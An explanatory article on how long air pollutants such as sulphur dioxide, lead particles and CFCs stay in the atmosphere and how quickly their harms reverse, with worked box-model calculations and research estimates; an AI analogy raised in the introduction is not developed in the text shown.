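# Atmospheric residence time and how quickly pollution harms reverse, with the question of an equivalent for AI

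## How a pollutant leaves the air once its source stops

Atmospheric residence time is the average time that a molecule or particle spends in the air before something removes it. Rain, contact with the ground and chemical reactions all remove pollutants, at very different speeds. Sulphur dioxide from a smelter is mostly gone from the air within days of the smelter's closing, while most of the refrigerant that leaked from an old refrigerator in 1990 is still there. Residence time is sometimes a good estimate of how soon the damage from a pollutant will ease after emissions stop, but sometimes it is wrong by centuries. A similar question applies to artificial intelligence, because copies of an AI model, the text it produced and its effects on people may all persist for a while after a company withdraws the model.

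Four pollutants cover most of the range of residence times. Sulphur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and smelting ores. Lead particles came largely from leaded petrol. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), manufactured gases that were used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels and clearing forests.

| Substance | Rough lifetime in the air |
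|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Days |
| Lead particles | One to a few weeks |
| CFCs | Decades to a century (CFC-11: 52 years; CFC-12: 102 years) |
| Carbon dioxide | No single figure; part of any release stays for millennia |

The CFC figures come from *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion*, a 2022 explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. According to the *Annex VII Glossary* from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, 15 to 40% of a carbon dioxide release is still in the air after 1,000 years. Carbon dioxide's adjustment time, the time an excess takes to disappear after the source stops, is far longer than the few years a single molecule spends in the air.

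### One reservoir with a source and a sink

A reservoir is a place where a substance collects, such as the air, the soil or the ocean. A sink is a process that removes the substance from a reservoir. The simplest model of air pollution treats the whole atmosphere as one reservoir with a source and a sink, like a bath with the tap running and the plug pulled.

Call the amount in the air C, in tonnes, and the emission rate E, in tonnes a day. Suppose the sink removes a fixed fraction k of whatever is there each day. Then the amount changes at the rate

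dC/dt = E − kC.

While C is small, the sink removes little and the amount climbs. As C climbs, so does removal, until the two flows match and the amount stops changing. Setting the left side to zero gives C = E/k. It is convenient to write τ (the Greek letter tau) for 1/k, which is a time, and the steady amount becomes

C = E × τ,

or emission rate times lifetime.

Now close the source. With E at zero, the equation says that the amount shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, and the solution is an exponential decay from the starting amount C0:

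C(t) = C0 · exp(−t/τ).

The lifetime τ of a pollutant that decays at a constant proportional rate is the time in which its amount falls to exp(−1), or about 37%, of its starting value. NOAA describes it equivalently as the time in which about 63% disappears. The half-life is the time in which half disappears, and it equals τ times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69τ. Teaching notes such as Vancouver Island University's *More on Residence Times and Box Models* (2008) recommend the half-life as easier to interpret, although the lifetime is easier to estimate from known removal rates.

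Residence time is the average time a molecule stays in the air. Some molecules leave within the hour and others stay for several lifetimes. Nobody can follow single molecules around the atmosphere, so in practice researchers divide the amount present by the rate of removal. Rodhe, in the 2000 textbook chapter *Modeling Biogeochemical Cycles*, calls this ratio the turnover time and explains that it equals the average stay in a steady state. In the model above, the ratio is C/(kC), which equals τ. Residence time and lifetime are therefore the same number here, provided that removal is permanent and proportional to the amount present.

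A proportional sink removes fewer tonnes a day as the amount of pollutant in the air falls. More than a third of the pollutant is therefore still present after one lifetime, which is the amount in the air on the day the source closed divided by that day's removal rate. The air would empty in one lifetime only if the sink kept removing pollutant at that day's rate.

The ratio also has to use the whole flow out of the reservoir, including any part that soon comes back. Rodhe gives the example of water vapour. Dividing the amount of water in the air by the rate of rain and snowfall gives an average stay of about 10 days. But water also passes directly from the air back to the surface, and ordinary budgets subtract that flow from evaporation instead of counting it as an outflow. Including it makes a water molecule's average stay substantially shorter than 10 days.

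Most substances have more than one sink. Each sink removes a fraction of the substance per year, equal to the inverse of its lifetime, and these fractions add. One example is methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent that damages the ozone layer. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, list lifetimes of 6.1 years for removal by the reactive molecule hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere, 38 years for removal in the stratosphere, and 94 years for uptake by the ocean. Adding 1/6.1, 1/38 and 1/94 gives about 0.20 a year, so the overall lifetime is 5.0 years. The fastest sink removes most of the substance, and without ocean uptake the overall lifetime would be only about three months longer.

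Methyl chloroform is also a fair test of the exponential curve, because industry almost completely stopped using it. Its concentration peaked in the early 1990s. *A perspective on time* (Prather and Holmes, 2013) describes its decline after 2000 as nearly uniform, at a proportional rate of about 0.18 a year. At that rate, a little under 1% of the starting amount would remain after 27 years, and NOAA records a 99% fall between 1993 and 2020. A lifetime of exactly 5.0 years would give a slightly faster decline of 0.20 a year. Small remaining emissions, which NOAA still put at 1,000 to 3,000 tonnes in 2020, would make the observed decline slower than that.

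### One tonne a day

Three imaginary factories each emit one tonne a day of a different pollutant. The pollutants have lifetimes of 2 days, 10 days and 52 years, the last matching CFC-11. Each factory runs until the amount of its pollutant in the air is steady, then shuts down.

| Lifetime | Steady amount in the air | Half gone after | 95% gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 tonnes | 1.4 days | 6 days |
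| 10 days | 10 tonnes | 7 days | 30 days |
| 52 years | about 19,000 tonnes | 36 years | 156 years |

The last column is three times the lifetime, since exp(−3) is about 0.05. For the same daily emission, far more of a long-lived pollutant builds up in the air, and it also takes longer to clear.

A pollutant takes as long to build up in the air as it does to clear. University of Washington lecture notes on the one-reservoir model give the same characteristic time, 1/k, for the approach to a steady amount and for the decay of the initial amount. The third factory would therefore have to run for 156 years to bring its pollutant to 95% of the steady amount, and few industrial sources have run that long. After 10 years it would have emitted about 3,650 tonnes, and about 3,300 tonnes would still be in the air.

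With 3,300 tonnes in the air, the sink removes only about 0.17 tonnes a day. If the owner halves emissions at that point, to 0.5 tonnes a day, the source still adds nearly three times as much as the sink removes, so the amount in the air keeps rising. The same cut at the first factory would bring the air to its new, lower level within a week. Rodhe gives sulphur hexafluoride, which has a turnover time of about 3,000 years, as a real example of a slowly removed gas. Its concentration was rising in the 1990s because so little was leaving, and would have risen whether emissions were increasing, level or falling.

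### The claim about harm, and what it rests on

The calculations so far describe only how much of a pollutant remains in the air. People usually want to conclude from them that residence time determines how fast the pollutant's harm reverses, which requires four additional premises.

1. Emissions really stop.
2. Removal is proportional to what is left, at one fixed rate.
3. The harm depends on the amount now in the air.
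4. The damaged system repairs itself quickly.

If emissions stop and removal is proportional to the amount remaining, that amount follows the exponential curve. If the harm depends on the amount, the ongoing harm to lungs, lakes or the ozone layer eases along the same curve. If repair is also quick compared with the pollutant's lifetime, the damage already done fades nearly as fast as the pollutant. A lake's ten-year recovery is slow compared with the lifetime of a pollutant that clears in a week, but fast compared with that of CFC-11.

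Even if every premise holds, the time until a harm ends depends on how far the amount of gas must fall, as well as on its lifetime. If the harm ceases once the amount falls below a fraction f of its starting level, the wait is τ × ln(1/f), where τ is the lifetime. For a gas with a 52-year lifetime, a harm that needs only a 10% reduction ends after about five and a half years, while one that needs a 90% reduction takes about 120.

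Banning the manufacture of a substance does not immediately end its emissions. If 10% of the old emissions continue, the amount in the air falls to 10% of its old level and stays there, however short the substance's lifetime. Products already sold can also keep leaking. If the first factory closes but its products leak 5% of their remaining contents each year, the pollutant's lifetime in the air is still two days, but the leak keeps replacing what is removed. The pollution therefore declines over decades, at the same rate as the leak.

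Any steady reservoir has a residence time, even if it does not empty exponentially. Rodhe uses the population of Sweden as an example. The average stay is almost 80 years, but people leave mainly in old age, whereas air molecules in a well-mixed reservoir all have the same chance of leaving on any given day. If births stopped, almost nobody would be left after 100 years, while a gas with an 80-year lifetime would still have 29% of its starting amount. A sink can also weaken as it fills up, or remove material faster as the load on it drops, so the rate measured today is a poor guide to the later rate. Material can also return to the air if it was only exchanged with the ocean or the soil. The decay then has several time scales, fast at first and slower later. Prather and Holmes complain that researchers often mistake the ratio of amount to removal rate for the decay time of a disturbance.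 The two are guaranteed to agree only for one substance in one reservoir, with linear removal that does not change over time.

Some pollutants can keep doing harm after they leave the air. In a year the first factory emits 365 tonnes, but the air never holds more than two of them. The other 363 have either broken down or landed somewhere. Any that broke down into harmless products no longer matter. But if they landed intact and do their damage in the soil or in a lake bed, clean air means only that no more is building up there. How long the harm lasts then depends on the residence time in the soil, which may be thousands of times longer than in the air. The harm may also depend on a dose that people took in years ago. In such cases, a short stay in the air means only that the pollutant arrived quickly, not that the harm will end quickly.

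The last premise concerns the recovery time, which is how long the damaged system needs to heal once the pollutant is gone. Suppose it heals the way the air clears, closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each year, with a recovery time of ten years. The average wait is then the pollutant's lifetime plus ten years. For the pollutant with a 52-year lifetime, the wait goes from 52 years to 62. For the other two, it goes from 2 days and 10 days to just over ten years, so the fivefold difference between their lifetimes no longer matters to anyone waiting for the lake to recover. The IPCC defines a changed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that.

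## Sulphur dioxide and lead particles: days to weeks

Sulphur dioxide and lead particles leave the air fastest of the four pollutants. Most of both enters the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where clouds and rain form. Lead is an element, so chemical reactions can't destroy it, and lead particles leave the air only by reaching the ground or the sea. Sulphur dioxide can also leave by reacting to form other compounds.

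### How sulphur dioxide leaves the lower air

In clear air, sulphur dioxide reacts with hydroxyl, the same molecule that removes methyl chloroform, and becomes sulphuric acid vapour, which condenses into fine sulphate particles. In clouds, the gas dissolves in water droplets, where ozone and hydrogen peroxide oxidise it to sulphate. Soil, plants and water also take up some of the gas before it reacts, a process chemists call dry deposition.

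Beirle, Hörmann and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the volcanic emission rate and atmospheric lifetime of SO2 from space*, give sulphur dioxide a lifetime of about two weeks for the reaction with hydroxyl alone, while cloud droplets convert the gas within days or even hours. How long a plume lasts therefore depends a good deal on the weather it drifts into.

The lifetime of sulphur dioxide also depends on region and season. Chen, van der A and colleagues (2025), in *SO2 emissions derived from TROPOMI observations over India using a flux-divergence method*, calculated it for cloud-free air over India by adding the rates of two removal processes, reaction with hydroxyl and dry deposition, and taking the inverse of the sum. They took hydroxyl concentrations from an atmospheric chemistry model. For dry deposition, they divided the depth of the well-mixed layer of air next to the ground by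 0.4 centimetres a second, the effective speed at which the gas moves into the surface. For a layer one kilometre deep, that gives a lifetime of 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours.

| Season in India | Hydroxyl alone | Dry deposition alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 31 hours | 62 hours | 19 hours |
| Spring | 18 hours | 120 hours | 15 hours |
| Summer | 16 hours | 75 hours | 12 hours |
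| Autumn | 22 hours | 70 hours | 16 hours |

Hydroxyl forms in sunlight and moist air, so the reaction is fastest in summer. In the other seasons it is faster in the south of India than in the north. Dry deposition is slowest in spring, when the mixed layer is deepest and the average molecule is farthest from the ground. (The last column is slightly lower than the seasonal averages would give, because Chen and colleagues combined the two rates in each grid cell before averaging.)

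The hydroxyl lifetimes of 16 to 31 hours are much shorter than two weeks, but Chen and colleagues based them on hydroxyl levels for late morning, close to the daily peak, in sunny air near the ground. The reaction happens mainly in daylight, so an average over day and night would be longer. Their total lifetimes still seem about right. As a check, they divided all the sulphur dioxide over India in the model by its emissions, which accounts for every sink, including cloud and rain. This gave lifetimes of about 9.5 hours in summer, 19 hours in spring and autumn, and 25.5 hours in winter.

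### Following a plume downwind

A steady source in a steady wind allows a more direct measurement, because the gas farther downwind has been in the air longer. Beirle and colleagues used Kīlauea, a Hawaiian volcano that emitted unusually large amounts of sulphur dioxide between March and November 2008. Trade winds carried the plume over the Pacific, where there was no other large source nearby.

The satellite instrument GOME-2 measures how much ultraviolet light sulphur dioxide absorbs, which gives the total amount of the gas above each patch of ocean. For each month, the researchers added up the gas across the whole width of the plume at each distance from the volcano, so that they would not mistake spreading for loss. They multiplied each sum by the wind speed to get the tonnes a day flowing past that distance, and divided the distance by the wind speed to get the age of the gas. Fitting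 an exponential decay to the flow at each age gave the volcano's emission rate (the flow at age zero) and the lifetime of the gas.

The monthly lifetimes ran from 16 to 57 hours and averaged 1.56 days. They were longest in summer, when there was least cloud, as one would expect if cloud droplets remove much of the gas. The uncertainty is about 40%, mostly from the plume's height, which affects both the satellite's sensitivity and the choice of wind speed. Other measurements are similar, at 15 to 26 hours for the Congolese volcano Nyamuragira and 19 hours, give or take 7, over the eastern United States in summer. Beirle and colleagues discarded satellite images with more than 20% cloud, so the lifetime under heavily overcast skies is probably shorter than they measured.

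A single lifetime can approximate the removal of sulphur dioxide, even though removal speeds up in clouds. Beirle and colleagues simulated 10,000 plumes in which the lifetime varied at random from 1 to 60 hours. When it changed every hour, the average plume still followed an exponential curve closely. The fitted lifetime was well below the average of the individual lifetimes, because short spells of fast removal take out a large share of the gas. It almost exactly matched the lifetime calculated from the average removal rate.

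With a lifetime of 1.56 days, 95% of a smelter's sulphur dioxide would be gone less than five days after it closed, but much of the sulphur would still be in the air as sulphate particles. According to the Indian figures, dry deposition removes only about 13% of the gas in spring and a third in winter, and the rest becomes sulphate.

### How particles leave

Large particles soon settle under their own weight. Sulphate and the lead from car exhausts are mostly in fine particles, which fall too slowly for settling to matter much. Rain removes most of these, after water condenses on them inside a cloud or droplets collect them. Some of the rest drift against leaves, soil or buildings and stick.

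Balkanski, Jacob and colleagues (1993), in *Transport and residence times of tropospheric aerosols*, estimated how much each route contributes to removing particles from the air. They used a global model of lead-210, a natural radioactive form of lead that travels on fine particles. Showers and thunderstorms accounted for 74% of removal, steadier, more widespread rain for 12%, and dry deposition for 14%. The particles stayed in the air for an average of about 5 days in the southern mid-latitudes and 10 to 15 days in the tropics. In the northern mid-latitudes, the average varied from about 5 days in winter to 10 in summer.

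Height mattered as much as latitude. Lead-210 that formed in the lowest 500 metres stayed in the air, on average, a quarter as long as lead-210 that formed high up. The model reproduced only 63% of the variation in yearly average concentrations among 85 measuring sites, and some of its regional errors came from simulating rain in the wrong places.

### A clock made of radon's decay products

Lead-210 can also be used to measure how long particles have been in the air. Radon, a radioactive gas, seeps out of the soil and decays within days into lead-210, which sticks to nearby fine particles. Lead-210 has a half-life of 22.3 years, so very little of it decays before it reaches the ground. The few atoms that do decay become bismuth-210, which has a half-life of 5 days and decays into polonium-210, which has a half-life of 138 days.

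A particle that has just picked up lead-210 carries almost no bismuth-210. The longer it stays in the air, the closer the activity (decays per second) of its bismuth comes to that of its lead, so the ratio of the two activities can be used to estimate how long the particle has been in the air.

In a steady state, the air gains one atom of bismuth-210 each time an atom of lead-210 decays. It loses bismuth-210 when the bismuth itself decays and when particles leave the air. Let A(Pb) and A(Bi) be the two activities, λ the proportional rate at which bismuth-210 decays, and T the residence time of the particles. The number of bismuth atoms is A(Bi)/λ, and particles carry a fraction 1/T of them out of the air each day, so

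A(Pb) = A(Bi) + A(Bi)/(λT).

With R for the ratio A(Bi)/A(Pb), this rearranges to

T = (1/λ) × R/(1 − R).

The value of 1/λ is the half-life divided by 0.69, or about 7.2 days. In *Determination of the mean aerosol residence times in the atmosphere*, Długosz-Lisiecka and Bem (2012) applied the method to air from central Łódź, Poland. They typically drew air through a filter for a week at a time, then measured the activities on the dust. One sample had a ratio of 0.48, which gives a residence time of 7.2 × 0.48/0.52, or about 6.7 days. Residence times for their 14 samples ranged from just over 1 day to 15 days, with an average of a little over 8.

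The ratio of polonium-210 to lead-210 should work the same way, but it gives much longer times. In one Łódź sample, the bismuth ratio gave 4.1 days and the polonium ratio 18.6 days. Długosz-Lisiecka and Bem attribute the difference to soil dust and smoke from coal-fired power stations. They assume that this older material carries equal activities of lead, bismuth and polonium, so its presence makes the particles in the air look older than they are. The error is larger for polonium because fresh particles contain so little of it. In one sample, 97% of the polonium came from the dust and smoke.

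We can correct for the old material under the same assumption, that it adds an equal but unknown activity to all three substances. The steady-state equations for bismuth and polonium then have two unknowns, the added activity and the residence time, and we can solve for both. The correction gives a residence time of 3.5 days for the sample with the conflicting ratios and lowers the average over all 14 samples only slightly, to just under 8 days.

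### Whether "weeks" is fair for lead

Published residence times for fine particles range from one day to two months. Much of this variation arises because the methods differ and cover different parts of the atmosphere.

The longest times come from *Measurement of 210Pb, 210Po, and 210Bi, in size-fractionated atmospheric aerosols* (2000), which reports 33 to 66 days from polonium ratios at several sites in North America. Soil dust and coal smoke could easily have inflated those times. Bismuth ratios from some of the same samples gave 6 to 67 days and are harder to dismiss, but they become very imprecise for old particles. A ratio of 0.85 means 41 days, 0.90 means 65 and 0.95 means 137. Długosz-Lisiecka and Bem consider the method usable only below 30 days, so the upper end of the bismuth range is weak evidence that particles stay in the air for two months.

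At the other extreme, Crova, Valli and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of airborne radon progeny assessment for atmospheric studies*, found that particles stayed in the air in Milan for about one day on average, with a range of 11 to 55 hours. They compared lead-210 with bismuth-214, another product of radon, which has a half-life of only 20 minutes and so indicates how much radon is in the local air. If there is little lead-210 for the amount of radon, the particles carrying the lead cannot have been there long. As a check, they also estimated the residence time from the depth of the mixed layer and the speed of dry deposition, and got 0.6 to 2.0 days.

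Both Milan methods cover only the shallow layer of air over the city, which averaged less than 200 metres deep in the daytime in December 2015. A particle that rises out of this layer is no longer measured but is still in the atmosphere. One day is therefore probably a fair estimate of how long a particle stays near street level in Milan, but too short for its total time in the atmosphere.

The best estimate for the troposphere as a whole comes from Semertzidou, Piliposian and Appleby (2016), in *Atmospheric residence time of 210Pb determined from the activity ratios*. Early studies had put the residence time at 4 to 7 days, using simple equilibrium equations that leave out two things: the global winds, which make bismuth ratios vary from place to place, and the exchange of air with the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere. Semertzidou and colleagues included both in a model of the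 northern mid-latitudes, where researchers have taken almost all the measurements. A residence time of around 10 days best fitted the measured ratios.

Lead from petrol probably stayed in the air for less time than that. Balkanski and colleagues point out that radon hardly dissolves in water, so storm updraughts carry it high into the atmosphere before it decays, while rain in the same updraughts washes out particles from near the ground. Much lead-210 therefore forms at high altitude, whereas exhaust lead entered the air at street level.

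Lead's residence time is closer to a week than to "weeks", but "weeks" is a fair description of how long the air takes to clear. With a lifetime of 7 to 10 days, 95% of the lead is gone after three or four weeks, apart from any that the wind picks up again from soil and road dust.

### Sulphur in the stratosphere lasts far longer

All these figures apply to the troposphere. The stratosphere has no rain to wash particles out, and its air mixes only slowly with the air below. SACS's *Sulphur dioxide in the Earth's atmosphere* puts the gas's lifetime at a few days in the troposphere and several weeks in the stratosphere. The difference is much larger for sulphate particles.

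The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines sent millions of tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere. In *Stratospheric residence time and the lifetime of volcanic stratospheric aerosols*, Toohey, Jia and colleagues (2025) estimate from satellite-based records that the resulting sulphate stayed there for about 22 months on average, and they consider less than 18 months unlikely. Twenty-two months is nearly 70 times as long as a 10-day stay in the troposphere.

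Most earlier researchers put the average stay at 12 months, but they had measured only the decay time, which is how long the sulphate took to decline once the decline had begun. Toohey and colleagues also put the decay time at 10 to 12 months. The average stay is roughly the decay time plus the delay before the decline began, which was 12 to 15 months. The delay occurred because the eruption put sulphur into the tropical stratosphere, where air moves slowly upwards, and most of the sulphate had to travel towards the poles before it could sink back into the troposphere.

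An exponential curve therefore fits badly, even when its average lifetime is right. With a lifetime of 22 months and no delay, 42% of the sulphate would have left in the first year, and 19% would have remained after three years. With a 12-month delay and then a 10-month decay time, none would have left in the first year, but only 9% would have remained after three. Anyone who judged from the first year alone would have thought the sulphate almost permanent.

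How long sulphur stays in the air also depends on where and at what height it enters, so a figure for sulphate's lifetime means little without both. Toohey and colleagues simulated weightless tracers and found that their residence time quadruples over the first four kilometres of the tropical stratosphere. Tracers in the lowest part of the stratosphere outside the tropics stayed for about six months. Tracers at the height of Pinatubo's plume stayed for about 40 months, much longer than the real sulphate did, probably because sulphate particles slowly fall.

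### Cleaner ship fuel and the loss of sulphate's cooling

Sulphate particles harm lungs and acidify soils and lakes, but they also cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and by increasing the number of droplets in clouds, which makes the clouds brighter. Sulphur dioxide emissions have masked about a third of the warming that would otherwise have occurred, according to *What are the causes of recent record-high global temperatures?* (Hausfather, 2025). Because sulphate leaves the troposphere quickly, its cooling effect ends soon after emissions stop, while the carbon dioxide from the same chimneys stays in the air and continues to warm the planet.

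In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, cut the maximum sulphur content of most ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping fell by 80%. Most of the extra sulphate over the shipping lanes must have gone within weeks. Climate scientists measure the effect as a forcing, the extra energy the Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre. In *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, Jordan and Henry estimated a forcing of 0.139 watts per square metre and attributed most of it to changes in clouds.

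The effect on temperature seems to be small. Of the eight studies Hausfather counts, seven put the warming from the ship-fuel rule at 0.03 to 0.08 °C. The eighth, led by the former NASA scientist James Hansen, put it at 0.2 °C, enough to explain nearly all the unusual warmth of 2023 to 2025. Hausfather's own central estimate is about 0.05 °C. Emission cuts on land have had a larger effect. China's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 70% since 2007, and Hausfather attributes about a quarter of global warming since then to the worldwide decline in these emissions.

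An effect as small as 0.05 °C is hard to separate from natural variation. Watson-Parris, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Surface temperature effects of recent reductions in shipping SO2 emissions*, ran a climate model 18 times with the cut in ship emissions and 18 times without it. On average, the cut produced 0.03 °C of warming for 2020 to 2040, with a range from 0.09 °C of cooling to 0.19 °C of warming. With only 10 of the 18 pairs, the average could be anywhere from about −0.05 to +0.05 °C. Some of the disagreement among studies may therefore come from running too few simulations.

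The newest estimate is higher. Smith, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations*, argue that most models assume particles that are too large for the small share of ships' sulphur that leaves the funnel already as sulphate. Particles measured in exhaust plumes are much finer, so the same mass of sulphur makes roughly ten times as many of them, which aff

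 clouds more. With finer particles, the forcing in their model rose from 0.10 to between 0.19 and 0.31 watts per square metre, and with a larger share of sulphur emitted as sulphate it reached 0.41. If warming rises in proportion, Hausfather's 0.05 °C would become about 0.1 to 0.2 °C.

The paper's referees found the question important but had doubts about the answer. One thought the conclusion too strong for a result from a single model. Another, Robert Wood of the University of Washington, pointed out that no estimate combining observations with models exceeds 0.14 watts per square metre. He also noted that ship pollution reduces the water in clouds along a real shipping lane but increases it in this model. For now, about 0.05 °C is still the best-supported figure, though the true one could well be higher.

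Even so, the warming takes longer to appear than the sulphate takes to clear, because the oceans take years to warm. In the simulations by Watson-Parris and colleagues, the warming peaked in 2029, about a decade after the cut, and no part of the globe showed a statistically clear change in the first five years. Natural variation is so large that the exact year means little, but a delay is expected.

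## Chlorofluorocarbons: decades in the air, and more in old foams and refrigerators

Rain, hydroxyl and contact with the ground clear sulphur dioxide and lead from the lower air within days or weeks, but they remove very little of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The two most important CFCs are CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to blow insulating foam, and CFC-12, the standard refrigerant in old refrigerators. Both were also spray-can propellants. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, all countries agreed to end essentially all production of both by 2010. Most of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air in 2010 is still there.

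### Why only the stratosphere destroys CFCs

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Hydroxyl usually attacks a gas by pulling off a hydrogen atom, and CFCs have none. They hardly dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out and the ocean takes up very little. Short-wavelength ultraviolet light can split them, but the oxygen and ozone overhead absorb nearly all of it before it reaches the troposphere.

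A CFC molecule drifts around the troposphere until rising air, mostly in the tropics, carries it into the stratosphere and above much of the ozone. There, ultraviolet light breaks it up and frees its chlorine, which destroys ozone. CFC-12 lasts about twice as long as CFC-11, mainly because it absorbs this light less readily and has to rise higher before it breaks up.

Methyl chloroform, the solvent with a lifetime of 5 years, would last 38 years if the stratosphere were its only sink, not far short of CFC-11's 52. Unlike CFC-11, it has hydrogen atoms, three of them, so hydroxyl destroys most of it in the lower air. Chemical companies relied on the same reaction when they developed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) as interim substitutes for CFCs. HCFCs also contain hydrogen, and they do much less damage to ozone than CFCs.

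Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) use an average of 5.5 years for air to get from the surface to the polar stratosphere in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone*. The 52-year lifetime is about ten times longer because only a small share of the atmosphere rises high enough in any one year, and much of the air that enters the stratosphere sinks back before ultraviolet light has destroyed its CFCs.

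### How researchers estimate the lifetimes

Researchers usually calculate a CFC's lifetime with a three-dimensional computer model of winds, sunlight and chemistry. They divide the total amount of the gas in the simulated atmosphere by the amount that breaks down each year. The result depends on how fast air moves through the upper stratosphere in the model, which varies between models.

| Source of estimate | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
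|---|---|---|
| International ozone assessment, 2003 | 45 years | 100 years |
| Average of several models, for 1960 to 2010 | 62.5 years | 113 years |
| NOAA's current figures | 52 years | 102 years |

The lifetime of CFC-11 could plausibly be 15 or 20% shorter or longer than 52 years, while estimates for CFC-12 agree better. Some of the spread reflects real change rather than error. In the models that Lickley and colleagues used, the lifetime of CFC-11 fell over the decades. While emissions were growing quickly, concentrations in the stratosphere, where CFCs break down, lagged several years behind those in the troposphere. The stratosphere therefore held less of the gas than it would have in a steady state, and less was destroyed relative to the total amount. Because the lifetime is the total amount divided by the rate of destruction, this made it longer. Once growth slowed, the stratosphere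 caught up and the lifetime fell. A single fixed lifetime is thus an approximation even for a gas with only one important sink.

Researchers can also estimate lifetimes from air samples that balloons or aircraft collect in the stratosphere. If the concentration of CFC-11 drops by 20% between two heights and that of CFC-12 drops by 10%, CFC-11 is disappearing about twice as fast, in proportion, so its lifetime is about half as long. This method gives only the ratio of the two lifetimes, so researchers need another method to find one of them. They must also correct for any recent growth in the concentration of either gas.

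Scientists are still revising their estimates of CFC lifetimes. Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues (2026) derived new lifetimes from observations for four less common CFCs, and the results for CFC-13 and CFC-115 fall outside the uncertainty ranges of earlier estimates. They conclude that factories may have emitted more of both gases than previously thought, because if a gas disappears faster than expected, it takes larger emissions to explain how much of it is in the air.

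### The wait for a 1980 level

Nobody is waiting for CFCs to disappear completely. The usual target for the ozone layer is its condition in 1980, before the Antarctic ozone hole appeared, when the air already contained a good deal of both gases. If emissions stop, the wait is again the lifetime times a logarithm, here that of the present amount divided by the target:

t = τ × ln(C_now/C_target).

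CFC-11 made up roughly 225 of every trillion molecules of air in 2020, compared with roughly 160 in 1980. If emissions had ended completely in 2020, CFC-11 would return to its 1980 level in about 18 years, assuming a lifetime of 52 years (52 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 225/160, which is 0.34). A lifetime of 45 years would make it 15 years, and a lifetime of 62.5 years would make it 21, so the return would come before 2045 under all three estimates.

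Emissions did not end, however, and a modest leak makes a great difference. With a constant leak E, the amount in the air falls towards Eτ instead of zero, and only the part above Eτ decays. The wait becomes

t = τ × ln[(C_now − Eτ)/(C_target − Eτ)].

Suppose leaks continue at a constant rate, each year replacing half the CFC-11 that the stratosphere destroyed in 2020. Then Eτ is half of 225, or about 112, and CFC-11 takes 45 years to return to its 1980 level instead of 18. If leaks replaced more than 71% of the 2020 loss (160 divided by 225), it would never return to that level. For a target this close to the present amount, the size of the remaining leak matters more than the uncertainty in the lifetime.

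Many gases deplete the ozone layer, so researchers add up the chlorine and bromine from all of them, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. This total, called equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine, is a steadier measure than the size of the ozone hole, which varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). NOAA (2026) attributes a greater loss of ozone the following year to weather.

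Because these gases have different lifetimes, their combined chlorine does not follow a single exponential decline. Lickley and colleagues found that most of the improvement since the peak around 2000 came from the rapid decline of methyl chloroform, along with falls in methyl bromide and halons (bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers). CFCs had declined only slightly, and increases in HCFCs had offset some of that decline. By 2025 the Antarctic stratosphere was about a third of the way back from the peak, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Extrapolating from the early improvement would give too early a recovery date, because the short-lived gases are mostly gone and the remainder is largely CFCs.

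NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to 1980 values around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full updated assessment is due at the end of 2026.

### New CFC-11 after 2012

Once researchers have a lifetime for a gas, they can calculate its emissions without asking anyone who makes it. They measure the concentration in two successive years, work out how much the stratosphere should have destroyed in between, and attribute any shortfall in the decline to new emissions. In the notation used so far,

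emissions during the year = C_next − C_now · exp(−1/τ).

A CFC-11 concentration of 225 parts per trillion amounts to about 5.2 million tonnes in the atmosphere. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 52 years, so the atmosphere should lose about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the amount fell by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been about 60,000 tonnes.

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2010, so emissions should have fallen as the gas in old products ran out. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had risen after 2012. Lickley and colleagues put the unexplained increase at around 10,000 tonnes a year and use an upper estimate of 13,000. The upper estimate is only a quarter of 1% of the CFC-11 in the air, but scientists could detect the increase because monitoring stations measure the concentration very precisely and a gas with a long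 lifetime changes slowly and predictably when nobody is adding to it.

Researchers could detect this increase while disagreeing about the lifetime because an error in a constant lifetime cannot produce a sudden rise in calculated emissions. If the true lifetime is 62.5 years and not 52, the stratosphere destroys only about 83,000 tonnes a year, and the calculated emissions fall from 60,000 tonnes to 43,000. That correction is larger than the entire anomaly, but it applies almost equally to every year, so it lowers the whole curve of emissions and leaves the upturn after 2012 in place.

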